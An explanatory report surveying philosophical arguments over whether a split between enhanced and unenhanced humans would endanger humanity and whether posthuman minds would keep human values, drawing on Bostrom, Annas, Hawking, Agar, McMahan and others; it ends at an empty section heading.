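# Enhanced and unenhanced humans: whether a division would endanger humanity, and whether post-human minds would keep human values

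## The two questions and the terms they use

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise people's capacities above what they would otherwise have been, whether through genes, drugs, implants or computation. Philosophers, biologists and futurists have argued for decades about where it might lead. Two of their questions are whether a division between enhanced and unenhanced humans would endanger humanity, and whether minds that had become much more than human would keep human values. Pessimists about the division expect it to end in violence or in the disappearance of unenhanced people. Optimists about values expect such minds to inherit human nature from the people they descend from, and so to be benign.

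Most participants fall roughly into two camps. Transhumanists hold that applied science can improve human nature, and they want enhancement to be widely available, with individuals free to choose it for themselves and their children. Bioconservatives oppose using technology to modify human nature and often call for broad bans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the camps this way in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), where he argues for the transhumanist side, and he admits that the description is crude.

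Any combination of yes and no answers to the two questions is possible. They are easy to confuse because both concern beings who might no longer count as human, which is why Aleksandra Kornienko (2025) treats them together in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*.

Suppose that a wealthy minority raises its children's intelligence far above the normal range and changes nothing else about them. A century later, the enhanced seize power and starve everyone else. They still love their children, quarrel over status and go to concerts. The division was deadly, but human values survived among the enhanced. Now suppose that the minority had also edited out sympathy and gradually lost interest in love and music. Everyone else still starves, and nothing we would recognise as worth caring about survives.

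In a happier future, enhancement gets cheap and spreads unevenly, so everyone falls somewhere on a continuum. Courts and elections still work, and people who live to 170 still tell jokes and mourn their dead. But a peaceful future could also go wrong if each generation accepts small changes that help it compete at work, and after enough generations the descendants are rich and orderly but enjoy nothing. This is an example of value drift, a change over time in what a mind or a population of minds aims at.

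So a good argument that the two groups would live in peace does little to show that human values would last, and vice versa. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) separates the objections to posthumanity for much the same reason. It places conflict between humans and posthumans among the empirical claims about what would happen to society. The objection that posthuman lives would be worse than ours is a claim about value, and someone could accept it without expecting any conflict.

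### Enhancement, posthumans and the routes to them

Much of the academic literature uses a narrower definition of enhancement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), the word normally refers to biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. That excludes computation, and so the most far-reaching changes. But the literature's point that no technology is an enhancement in itself also applies to the broader definition. The same ankle surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win. Because the developers of almost any enhancement will be able to point to patients who need it, it is hard to hold enhancement back by regulating research.

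A posthuman is a descendant of humans, biological or digital, whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. Under Bostrom's more exact test, a being is posthuman if at least one of three general capacities greatly exceeds the maximum that any current human could reach without new technology. The three are healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding appropriately to other people). Because one capacity is enough, a person with an ordinary mind who stayed fit for 300 years would qualify. A child whose genes gave it a slightly better memory would be enhanced but far from posthuman.

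Embryo selection is the route to enhancement that parents can already buy. They conceive several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA, and the parents pick one. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, the start-up Nucleus Genomics says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offer predictions about height and even intelligence. The genetics researcher Ralph Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations call such promises premature and reckless, and that scientists disagree on the subject. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others cannot buy.

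Selection can only choose among the embryos that two parents produce. Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA so early that every cell of the resulting person carries the change and the person can pass it on. Kornienko points out that this too requires IVF, since nobody can safely reach an embryo conceived naturally. Kornienko also judges the standard editing tool, CRISPR/Cas9, still too unreliable for embryos that will become children. However, Tangermann (2026) reported in June, in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Making gene-edited babies remains illegal, but Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

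Brain-computer interfaces work on people already born. A device, usually an implant, reads signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. One patient with an implant from the company Neuralink has used it to play a computer game, an ability that Kornienko doubts any genetic change could provide. The implant gives the brain a new channel to the outside world but does not by itself increase intelligence.

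Whole brain emulation is still hypothetical and far more radical. It would involve scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy, called an emulation or "em", would start out with the memories and character of the person scanned. It would meet Bostrom's test for being posthuman almost at once, at least on healthspan, because software need not age.

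This report compares enhanced humans with artificial intelligence. An AI system can also come to exceed human capacities, but it does not begin as a human embryo or brain. Any human traits it has come from its training data and its designers' choices. Bostrom made this comparison in 2005 when discussing a being capable enough to take over the planet. He wrote that anyone who meant to create or become such a being would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations, and gave the programmer of a superintelligent machine as an example.

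### What "a threat to humanity" can mean

The plainest meaning of "endanger humanity" is mass killing. The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues have this in mind when they warn of genocide between posthumans and "normals".

A species can also be replaced without violence, if its members have fewer children, lose out in competition for resources, or merge into another population. This may have happened to the Neanderthals. Kornienko notes that there is no substantial evidence of mass violence against them, and that research points to a poorer ability to cope with a changing climate, competition with *Homo sapiens*, and interbreeding. The physicist Stephen Hawking's warning about future "superhumans" also describes replacement without violence. He expected that unimproved humans would be unable to compete and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant".

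People disagree about whether replacement would be bad if no one suffered by it. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the process brings suffering or early death, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided to have no children. Torres holds a view of this kind. On further-loss views, the state is bad too, because of the people, projects and happiness that will never exist. A third group thinks that being extinct would be better than carrying on.

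The answer also depends on who counts as human. Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists include any successors we might have, even entirely non-biological ones. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without "human extinction" taking place, and two people who both say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines humanity broadly as Earth-originating intelligent life, and sees no reason to suppose that the boundary of a biological species matches what we have reason to value. He argues that if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and that permanently preventing such a change might be one. Torres replies that people who hold such views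 favour the extinction of humanity if "humanity" means our species, since *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans. The view that it would be acceptable or good for other minds to replace humans is now called successionism.

Finally, a threat to humanity can be a threat to whatever makes the future worth having. The term "existential risk" covers this as well as extinction. Bostrom defines it as a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A civilisation that collapses and never recovers could meet this definition. So could one that reaches the height of technology but uses it poorly, which Bostrom calls a "flawed realization". In one of his examples, machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy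 the future's immense wealth.

By Bostrom's figures, this last kind of loss could be far larger than the others. He estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ life-years for biological humans, or at least 10⁵⁴ if most minds run on computers. Nearly all of the potential would then lie with digital minds, so what those minds were like would matter more than almost anything else. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a year of emulated life counts as much as a year of biological life. Many people would reject at least one of these assumptions.

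Extinction is a matter of fact, but whether a future is flawed is a value judgement, and Bostrom expects people to disagree about futures in which human nature has been transformed. Two observers could disagree about whether the same posthuman civilisation was an existential catastrophe or a success. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys several rival definitions and finds the notion not completely clear.

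### What "keeping human values" can mean

When writers ask whether posthumans would keep human values, some mean drives and emotions, such as fear, affection, ambition and jealousy. Others mean norms about how to treat other people, such as the rule against killing the weak. Still others mean activities that people enjoy for their own sake, like music or friendship. A mind could keep any one of these without the other two.

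Human history shows that the emotions can be present without the norms. Bostrom counts murder, genocide and torture among the things human nature produces, and the people who committed them had human feelings. This matters for the economist Robin Hanson's forecast that emulations ("ems") would keep human nature because they would be copies of human brains. If Hanson is right, ems would feel much as we do, but that would not settle whether they would spare those weaker than themselves. It is just as easy to imagine the norms without the emotions. We could live safely alongside a being that scrupulously respected everyone's rights but took no pleasure in anything, though it would be sad if such beings succeeded us.

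Norms are also hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a follower of Kant would look for moral improvement in how people assess their motives, a follower of Aristotle in practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume in sympathy. They have no common baseline for judging whether a changed mind has become morally better or worse.

Whether a posthuman would value the same activities as humans depends on how broadly the activities are described. Bostrom imagines a 170-year-old posthuman who has invented new art forms, plays a game that mixes virtual reality with dance and humour, and listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. These pastimes are all new if described narrowly, but in broader terms the posthuman still loves music and play. Bostrom uses the scene to make it plausible that becoming posthuman could be good for us, and it is persuasive largely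 because everything in it extends something readers already enjoy. It doesn't help us assess a mind whose pleasures had no human counterpart.

Many disputes about enhancement arise because people shift between meanings like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces many apparent disagreements to the word "human", which can mean a member of *Homo sapiens* or a being with moral status, meaning that its interests count and it is protected from being sacrificed for others. "Threat" and "values" cause similar confusion. One writer shows that our species would come to an end and concludes that everything worth having would end with it. Another shows that emulations would have human emotions and concludes that ordinary people would be safe among them. Both arguments need another premise, which their opponents usually reject.

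### When human nature would have changed

In this debate, human nature means the traits, especially of mind and behavior, that nearly all humans share and that people think important. Kornienko takes this working definition from the philosopher Norman Daniels, along with a test for when human nature has changed. Under that test, human nature has changed when a trait that is important to us changes greatly and the change is widespread in the population.

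Daniels illustrates the conditions with examples. Pigs whose organs produce human proteins have undergone a real biological change, but nobody would say that pig nature had changed, as they would if pigs could talk. A small rise in everyone's empathy would be too slight to count as a change in human nature. If a few people became extremely shy, or even learned to read minds, they would be outliers in an unchanged species. If most people became very shy, however, society itself would be different.

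Daniels thinks genetics is unlikely to change human nature because the change would have to be widespread. *The ethics of impossible and possible changes to human nature* (2012) summarises the argument that genetic interventions work on one individual at a time, while "nature" describes human beings as a whole. Kornienko adds that, in practice, most future parents would have to give up natural conception for IVF and then alter the same trait in their children, which is hard to imagine unless the procedure became very cheap and social pressure very strong, or a totalitarian state forced it on them.

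Kornienko also argues that large changes have happened before and left us human. World life expectancy rose from 34.1 years in 1913 to 71.0 in 2021 without any genome editing. This example only partly supports the argument, because much of the gain came from fewer deaths in childhood, which changes how many people reach old age more than it changes what people are like. Kornienko also cites the internet, which is a better example. The philosopher Tim Lewens would rather drop the concept of human nature from the enhancement debate, because he thinks it brings no benefit there.

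Daniels's test is useful for the question about values but is almost no help with the question about danger. By its standard, a hundred people with radically altered minds would not change human nature, but they might be enough to do enormous harm. The test is also less reassuring about emulations than about genetic changes. Genetic changes would spread one baby at a time, through parents who want different things for their children, whereas whoever controlled a single altered emulation could run a million copies of it. If emulations count as part of the population, a change could become widespread without many people having chosen it.

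## The case that a divided humanity would be in mortal danger

The best-known argument that enhancement could end in mass killing comes from three US law scholars. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) call for an international treaty against human cloning and against genetic changes that children would inherit. They wrote five years after Dolly the cloned sheep was announced, and most of their article deals with the safety of cloning and gaps in national laws. Their argument about the human species takes up little more than a paragraph, and they present it as the one that had received the least attention.

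### From better children to genocide

Annas and colleagues think that once parents can have a child cloned, they will soon try to improve on the original by having the cell nucleus altered first. If nobody manages it, the danger ends there. If someone does, Annas and colleagues expect a new species or subspecies of humans to emerge, whose members will probably see ordinary people as inferior, even as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people may see the new humans as a threat and, if they can, kill them first. Because of this "predictable" potential for genocide, Annas and colleagues describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction and an unaccountable genetic engineer as a potential bioterrorist.

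Annas and colleagues draw on the biologist Lee Silver to describe the split, who predicted that parents would buy genetic advantages much as they now buy early schooling, until humanity had divided into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". They dismiss the hope that everyone might get the same improvements. By their figures, fewer than 10% of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care at the time, and more than forty million Americans had no health insurance.

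Those who make this case expect hostility because people have repeatedly used differences between groups to justify genocide. They also argue that human rights rest on our all belonging to one species, and that the survival of the species depends on respect for those rights. A second human species would therefore give people another difference to fight over and also remove the shared basis on which they now object to slavery and slaughter.

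"Predictable" is too strong a word for a chain this long. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four steps had a 70% chance: the improvements work, the improved people become a separate group, they come to despise everyone else, and one side attacks. The chance of all four would be about 24%. But a 24% chance of genocide would still be a very good reason to stop, so the argument doesn't depend on the outcome being predictable.

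The historical evidence also fits poorly with the argument's step about species, because past genocides took place between people who barely differed biologically. Kornienko doubts that gene editing could produce a separate species at all. That doubt might defeat the argument if it depended on a separate species, but it probably doesn't, because a visible and resented group would be enough. Genetics is then one possible source of division among many, and it is less clear why it needs its own treaty.

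### The proposed treaty

Annas and colleagues discussed a draft of their Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species at a conference at Boston University in September 2001 and revised it afterwards. Article 1 would require every member state to take all reasonable action, including criminal laws, against anyone who tries to start a pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells that carry an intentional, inheritable genetic modification. Article 2 would do the same for cloning. Article 3 would require states to supervise fertility clinics and laboratories that use human embryos, sperm or eggs. Article 4 would set up a conference of the member states and a secretariat. Article 5 forbids reservations, so no state could join while exempting itself from part of the text, and Article 6 defines the terms.

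Annas and colleagues left enforcement mostly open. They wanted monitoring bodies that would publicly denounce violators, and two new international crimes: starting a pregnancy to create a human clone, and starting one with a genetically altered embryo. They argued that national bans were not enough because a determined doctor can cross a border. When American lawmakers threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning people, he said he would open a clinic in Mexico or join a project in Japan. A ban would also shift the burden of proof to anyone who wanted to alter the species, because they would first have to get the law changed. Annas and colleagues thought that only a body representing everyone on the planet should make such a decision.

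The draft treaty does not closely match the danger. Article 1 makes no exception for disease, so correcting the gene for sickle-cell anaemia in an embryo would be as illegal as trying to raise its intelligence, even though nobody fears that this correction would lead one group to enslave another. Annas and colleagues also supported a total ban because they considered any such attempt an unsafe and unethical experiment on a child, which they thought justified the treaty by itself. Embryo selection, the one route to enhancement that parents can already buy, would stay legal because it changes no DNA. Brain implants and whole brain emulation would also stay legal because the draft does not mention them.

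Governments negotiated only about cloning. In August 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child, and were willing to leave inheritable changes to a second round. About eighty countries attended the first meeting, in February 2002. Nearly all of them supported a ban, though the United States would accept one only if it also covered cloning for research. On 6 November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to suspend the talks until late 2005, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In February 2005 the committee settled for a non-binding text, according to McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning*. A treaty on inheritable changes would have been even harder to conclude, since states could not agree on one for a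 practice that almost all of them condemned. Annas and colleagues themselves cite Gregory Stock, a supporter of such changes, who argued that every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market.

### Why each side might strike first

Annas and colleagues say little about why ordinary people would attack a group that had not yet harmed them. A small calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, makes the reasoning clearer.

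Suppose that a side would lose 100 if the other attacked it, and that it could remove the threat by striking first at a cost of 20. If it waits, its expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by 100. Striking is the cheaper choice once

chance of being attacked × 100 > 20,

which means once the chance passes 20%. At 25%, for example, waiting costs 25 on average and striking costs 20. A side could therefore believe that peace was three times as likely as war and still attack.

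Mutual fear could also start a war that neither side wanted. Suppose ordinary people think there is a 10% chance that the enhanced want to enslave or kill them, which is too low to make them attack. Even peaceful enhanced people might strike first, though, because they feared an attack. If ordinary people put the chance of that at 15%, the total danger rises to 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%, which is high enough to give them a reason to strike. Enhanced people who follow this reasoning then have more reason to expect an attack than they had before.

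The example applies only under several conditions. There must be two sides, each able to decide and act as one, and people must know which side they belong to. A first strike must also work. If it failed half the time, and failure brought on the full loss of 100, the attacker would expect to lose 20 plus 50, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 70%. The loss of 20 must include everything an attacker risks, such as prison, lost trade and the deaths of friends on the other side. Bostrom objects mainly to this part of the argument, because he thinks laws and institutions already restrain many groups that could destroy their neighbours. There must also be no less damaging remedy, because a side that could protect itself with defences or inspections at a loss of 5 would have no reason to accept a loss of 20 by going to war. Finally, both sides must lack a convincing way to show that they are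 peaceful.

The balance of power between the sides would also change over time. The first posthumans of the kind that Annas and colleagues fear would be babies. They would be easy to kill, but any danger from them would be decades away and very uncertain. Once they had grown up and gained power, an attack on them would probably fail. Ordinary people would therefore have a reason to act early on weak evidence, while the enhanced would have a reason to wait, because their position would improve every year. If violence came early, enhanced children would be the most likely victims. Annas and colleagues worry in the preamble to their treaty that cloned and altered people might lose their own human rights, though readers tend to remember only the threat that posthumans would pose to ordinary people.

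On this view, a ban has the advantage of acting early without killing anyone. But the arguments used to win support for a ban could make things worse if it failed. If people are persuaded that posthumans will predictably slaughter them, a first strike will look more sensible to them. Bostrom objects to "alarmist pictures" of technologically modified people because he thinks they get in the way of tolerance, and the example suggests a more direct danger, that they could encourage an attack.

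### Losing without a war

Hawking warned that unimproved humans would "die out, or become unimportant" at least as early as his 1996 lecture *Life in the Universe*. He predicted that during the next century people would learn to modify intelligence and instincts such as aggression. Governments would pass laws against it, but some people would be unable to resist improving their memory, disease resistance and lifespan. He expected a race of self-designing beings to take over, improving itself faster and faster. According to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace Us. Was He Right?*, Hawking made the same prediction in nearly the same words in an essay published by the Sunday Times in October 2018.

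The lecture is less gloomy than the quotation. Hawking's main fear was that humans still had the aggressive instincts of cave dwellers and might destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or an engineered virus. He thought natural selection was much too slow to help, since by his estimate the useful information in human DNA changes by about one bit a year, but redesigning ourselves might help. If the redesigned race could reduce its risk of self-destruction, he expected it to spread to other planets and stars. He mentions the fate of unimproved humans in two sentences, as a political problem that would arise during this change.

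Hawking gave almost no argument for this prediction, and its two halves need very different support. It's easy to see how ordinary people could become unimportant if enhanced people won the elections, ran the companies and made the discoveries. But people who lose every competition can still survive if they have property, or relatives or a state to support them. They would die out only if they had too few children or if their children were enhanced. Having enhanced children might involve no harm. If every ordinary couple chose enhancement for its children, unenhanced humans would be gone within a lifetime, and nobody would have lost anything they wanted to keep. Hawking's prediction covers both that future and one in which unenhanced people starve.

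In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar fears that radically enhanced people might oppress the rest, neglect them, or pressure them to accept enhancement too. Of these, only oppression requires some ill will. Neglect can result from indifference, and pressure can build up without anyone intending it. If schools set their exams for enhanced pupils, a mother who would rather live in a world without enhancement might still buy it for her daughter. So even if everyone chose enhancement, that would not show that everyone welcomed it.

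Enhancing people gradually would not solve this problem. *Weak transhumanism* answers some of Agar's objections to radical enhancement with a programme of moderate steps. Each step would be moderate relative to the person's own baseline, measured at the age of two or later, and some steps would come before birth or in infancy. The aim is to keep people from losing their values or their identity as their abilities grow. This may well help those who take the steps, but people who take none would end up just as far behind, only later.

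### Whether the enhanced would count for more

Laws protect the weak from the strong only when the weak have legal rights, so some of the most serious arguments about the division concern moral status. If enhanced people came to count for more than ordinary people, the protection ordinary people now have might weaken, perhaps without anyone breaking any rules.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama connects equal rights with "Factor X", an essential quality unique to humans that gives every person a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He argues that denying this puts us on "a very perilous path". Bostrom, who calls the quality mysterious, interprets Fukuyama's worry as being that new kinds of enhanced people might cause infants, people with mental disabilities or unenhanced people in general to lose some of their current moral status. Liberal democracy, which depends on equal dignity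 for all, would then lose its foundation.

Factor X is so vague that the worry is hard to assess. If every human has it regardless of talent, a better memory should not affect it, and enhanced and ordinary people would remain equals. If it is an ability, people already have it in different amounts, and equality has survived those differences. Fukuyama could make the psychological claim that equality depends on people continuing to believe in a shared quality. Hughes, in *Beyond The Human Race*, rejects the history behind that claim, denying that people ever granted one another rights simply because they recognised a biological likeness.

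Bostrom also appeals to history. Fukuyama seems to assume that moral recognition has a fixed total, so that whatever newcomers gain, someone else must lose. Bostrom finds no evidence for this. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property or noble birth, to women and to non-white people, and he sees no reason why they could not extend it to posthumans without reducing anybody else's. This is a good answer to the fear that equal status cannot be extended to more people, but it is weaker against the fear that some people might claim a higher status, because each group in Bostrom's list gained a status that others already held and none claimed a higher one. Societies have also at times withdrawn equal status, as Germany did when it stripped its Jewish citizens of their rights.

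Philosophers disagree about whether any being could have a higher moral status than persons. In this debate, a person is usually a being who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable, and be held accountable. Most people think persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one to benefit others. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, points out that hardly anyone believes this without exception, since most of us would allow killing one innocent person if nothing else could save a very large number. If so, inviolability comes in degrees, and some beings might have more of it than we do.

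McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who live longer and can be much happier. If someone may kill one innocent person only if doing so would save about a thousand others from wrongful killing, McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one of us. To justify killing one supra-person, it might be necessary to save 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

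The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there is any moral status higher than personhood. He regards personhood as a threshold that a being crosses if it can reason practically at all, so those who reason brilliantly have no more moral status than those who reason badly. Making a person better at practical reasoning, he argues, would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He accepts that a higher status may be conceivable, but he does not find the idea convincing until someone can describe what would qualify a being for it.

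McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about enhancements that only increase the abilities we have, but he thinks enhancement might also produce new ones, much as self-consciousness emerged from simpler capacities in animals. For example, a being might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from its own point of view. He also distrusts the view that every animal falls below a line in moral status, every human falls above it, and no status is higher than ours, which he calls "too congenial to be true". He admits that his speculations prove nothing. His own subject also gives Buchanan's side some support. Most people believe that a human with very severe cognitive limitations has the same status as anyone else, despite an enormous difference in ability. If they are right, a similar difference between posthumans and us need not lower our status.

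Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, goes further than McMahan and argues that a higher moral status is probable. To answer Buchanan's point about thresholds, he compares moral status to a language school with three levels of Spanish class. Small differences in ability don't change a student's placement, but a large enough improvement moves the student up a level. Similarly, all present humans could have the same moral status even if there is a higher one.

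Agar also explains why nobody can describe the higher level. If a mental capacity defines it, anyone who fully understood the capacity would already have it, just as anyone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the key steps of the proof. He concludes that we should defer to what sincere and much more intelligent beings would say, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. He uses induction to predict what they would say. We know of three levels: rocks, which have a status of zero, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons. There is no upper limit to practical reasoning, so it would be surprising if the levels stopped at ours. Agar thinks this inference is stronger than the one from life on Earth to intelligent life elsewhere, which rests on a single case.

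Three cases are still very few, and without the rock Agar has only two levels and a single step between them. Each step he describes also adds a new kind of capacity, since sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons, unlike sheep, can reason about their conduct. That pattern fits McMahan's suggestion about new capacities better than the idea that more of the same reasoning would eventually be enough. Deference raises a further problem, because we would be taking the word of beings who would gain from it, and we would be unable to check either their reasoning or their sincerity.

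Who is right may not matter much for the safety of ordinary people. Slaveholders acted on a false belief in their own superiority, and enhanced people could do the same even if Buchanan is right that no higher status exists. Agar, though, assumes that "post-persons", his name for beings with the higher status, never mistreat anyone, and argues that ordinary people would still be in danger.

The danger is that post-persons could justifiably sacrifice us. Some sacrifices are already morally permissible in what Agar and McMahan call supreme emergencies, as when a few workers must die to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. Agar adds "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit. It is wrong to kill a person in a medical experiment, however useful the results, yet most people accept lethal experiments on monkeys that might lead to treatments for human diseases.

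Agar considers two explanations of why persons have this protection. The first is that we can reason, in which case we would keep it whoever else existed. The second is that we have the highest status of all the beings involved, in which case we would lose it when post-persons arrived. He thinks the second more likely, because in every case we know of, higher beings are permitted to use lower ones for their benefit, as when rabbits eat carrots or people experiment on monkeys. Post-persons with diseases of their own might find us ideal experimental subjects, since they would be descended from us. They might also find uses for human bodies that we cannot imagine. We could expect little in return. In the same way, monkeys suffered in the development of a Parkinson's treatment, but nobody puts a monkey on the waiting list for it ahead of a human patient.

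Agar concludes that creating such beings would be wrong. He compares them to people with enormous needs that would take precedence over ours. He argues that we have no duty to create them, and that if we don't, their needs never arise. He doesn't claim certainty, but he thinks a moderate chance of a sufficiently bad outcome is enough to require caution, as with climate change. He would therefore avoid any degree of cognitive enhancement that risked raising moral status. If he is right, courts and constitutions would offer less protection than people hope, because just laws would permit the sacrifices.

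Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. He points out that Agar predicts how post-persons would treat us from how people treat animals, even though people often treat animals badly and Agar's post-persons never do wrong. The right comparison would be a world in which humans treated animals only in justified ways. Animals in that world might get compensation for the harm done to them, and might be no worse off than if humans had never existed.

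Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if ordinary people ended up worse off. He asks the reader to imagine a world with all the present animals but no persons, and a godlike observer who must decide whether to add persons. Doing so would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not obvious that the observer should refuse. Post-persons might have even better lives than ours. If they began as ordinary people who were then enhanced, they would also benefit by becoming harder to sacrifice. Elsewhere, Douglas argues that ordinary people might lose some protection from harm, but the overall distribution of protection need not get worse, since others would have gained.

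The inconsistency Douglas finds seriously weakens Agar's prediction. Douglas's other arguments concern whether creating post-persons would be worth the losses, and they allow that ordinary humans might bear those losses. In his thought experiment an outside observer decides, whereas we would be deciding from the animals' position. Someone could agree with Douglas that the world would be better with post-persons in it and still have good reason to fear them.

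## The case that law and trade would hold a mixed society together

Annas and colleagues predict genocide, and Bostrom replies that most people already live near others who could easily kill them, yet killings are rare. He grants that some group may always decide that another is fit for slavery or slaughter. But modern societies have laws against such acts and institutions that can enforce them, and these work even though citizens differ greatly in ability. Peaceful countries already contain many people with reduced physical or mental capacities, and others who are exceptionally strong, healthy or clever. Enhanced people would extend this range, and Bostrom sees no reason why that should tear society apart.

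He also doubts that there would be two sides. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with the continuum of people who have none. One reason to agree, from Kornienko, is that parents want different things. Some would choose musical talent and others physical strength, and some would want a pushy child who could succeed on Wall Street and others a kind one. Children enhanced in these different ways would have little in common except, probably, good health.

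Bostrom points out that the tallest 90% of the population could in principle get together and kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. He concludes that a well-organised society can hold together even though it contains many possible coalitions that could exterminate everyone else.

He doesn't explain why the tall never try it, but it's probably because they have short parents and children and would gain very little. Anyone just above the cut-off would also have reason to worry, because killing the shortest tenth creates a new shortest tenth. The same would be true if enhancement varied smoothly, and that would also weaken the case for a first strike, which assumes two sides whose members know where they belong. But height brings hardly any power, and people don't organise their lives around it. They have massacred each other over religion and ancestry, which run in families and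 often go with wealth, as enhancement might. Kornienko concedes that the public could come to see enhanced people as a separate species whatever their genes were like, since racism has never needed a genetic basis. So the height example shows that people who can exterminate a minority won't necessarily do it, but some divisions are much more dangerous than height.

### The exception for a being that could take over

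Bostrom makes one exception, for beings so capable that one or a few of them could take over the planet. In that case he relies on their creators' duty to give them humane inclinations rather than on laws and institutions. He sets the case aside as science fiction, far from the gradual improvement of human health and abilities.

Laws restrain a strong man because the police, the courts and the army are together much stronger than he is. The argument from institutions fails once some group is stronger than all of them, or staffs all of them. Bostrom's reply is therefore convincing for a generation of children with better memories and fewer diseases, but it hardly applies to the posthumans Annas and colleagues fear, whose abilities would greatly exceed anyone's today. A continuum of abilities doesn't rule out such posthumans, because the people at its upper end could become far more capable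 than the rest.

Kornienko answers part of this worry by pointing to existing elites. Academic mathematicians reason far better than the average person, and professional basketball players are far taller and stronger. Both groups have many opportunities to form exclusive communities, but neither has produced a supremacist movement. According to Kornienko, poverty, poor education and low status are more common among today's supremacists than exceptional ability.

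Mathematicians are a weak test, though, because they don't rule anyone and they depend on others for food and protection, so a war on the less numerate would ruin them. Slaveholding planters are a closer comparison. They were rich, often well educated, and held supremacist views, but a planter who killed his slaves would have had no harvest. That dependence didn't prevent terrible cruelty, but it gave planters a reason not to exterminate the people they enslaved. Enhanced people with good enough machines might not have that reason.

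### Rights for persons

The sociologist James Hughes thinks a mixed society would need to give rights to persons rather than only to humans. Persons could include humans, posthumans and great apes. Nobody would then lose rights by ceasing to be human, and ordinary humans would keep theirs whatever else came to exist.

The blog post *Citizen Cyborg* (2011) summarises a chapter of *Humanity's End* in which Agar answers Hughes. Agar first objects that, historically, the morality that guides a society's behaviour has usually had little connection with philosophers' ideals, so a better theory of rights might change nothing. A defender of Hughes could reply that radically enhanced people would also reason better about morality. Agar therefore uses two leading moral theories to consider what they might conclude if they reasoned well.

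The first is contractualism, which holds that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. John Rawls, its most famous modern defender, argued that people who chose their institutions without knowing their own traits and privileges would choose equal rights for all. Agar thinks this result depends on people having roughly equal power to thwart one another. Posthumans might agree to ignore their wealth when they bargained but see no reason to ignore their enhancements. He compares unenhanced humans to guide dogs and police dogs, which get food, shelter and affection for cooperating with humans, but not equal rights.

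Under consequentialism, the second theory, people should do whatever has the best overall results. Peter Singer has used it to argue against most of the ways in which humans treat animals, but he accepts that some animal testing may be justified, because when every option harms someone, the right choice is the one with the best total result. Posthumans with richer lives and more preferences might likewise conclude that harming us is justified. Agar mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that uploaded minds will spread through the universe and put all available matter to use, which would include human bodies.

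Agar admits that some of this is fanciful. Unlike laboratory animals, humans can argue back, although he suspects that posthumans would find our arguments unimpressive. In the end, he favours limits on radical enhancement over a complete ban.

The objection from consequentialism matters only if posthumans are consequentialists. A theory that forbids using any person merely for the benefit of others would protect us much better, unless Agar is right that beings of higher moral status would be exempt from it. The objection from contractualism is harder to avoid because it concerns power. The law could include ordinary humans, as Hughes proposes, but somebody strong enough to enforce it would still need a reason to do so.

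### Humans as retirees

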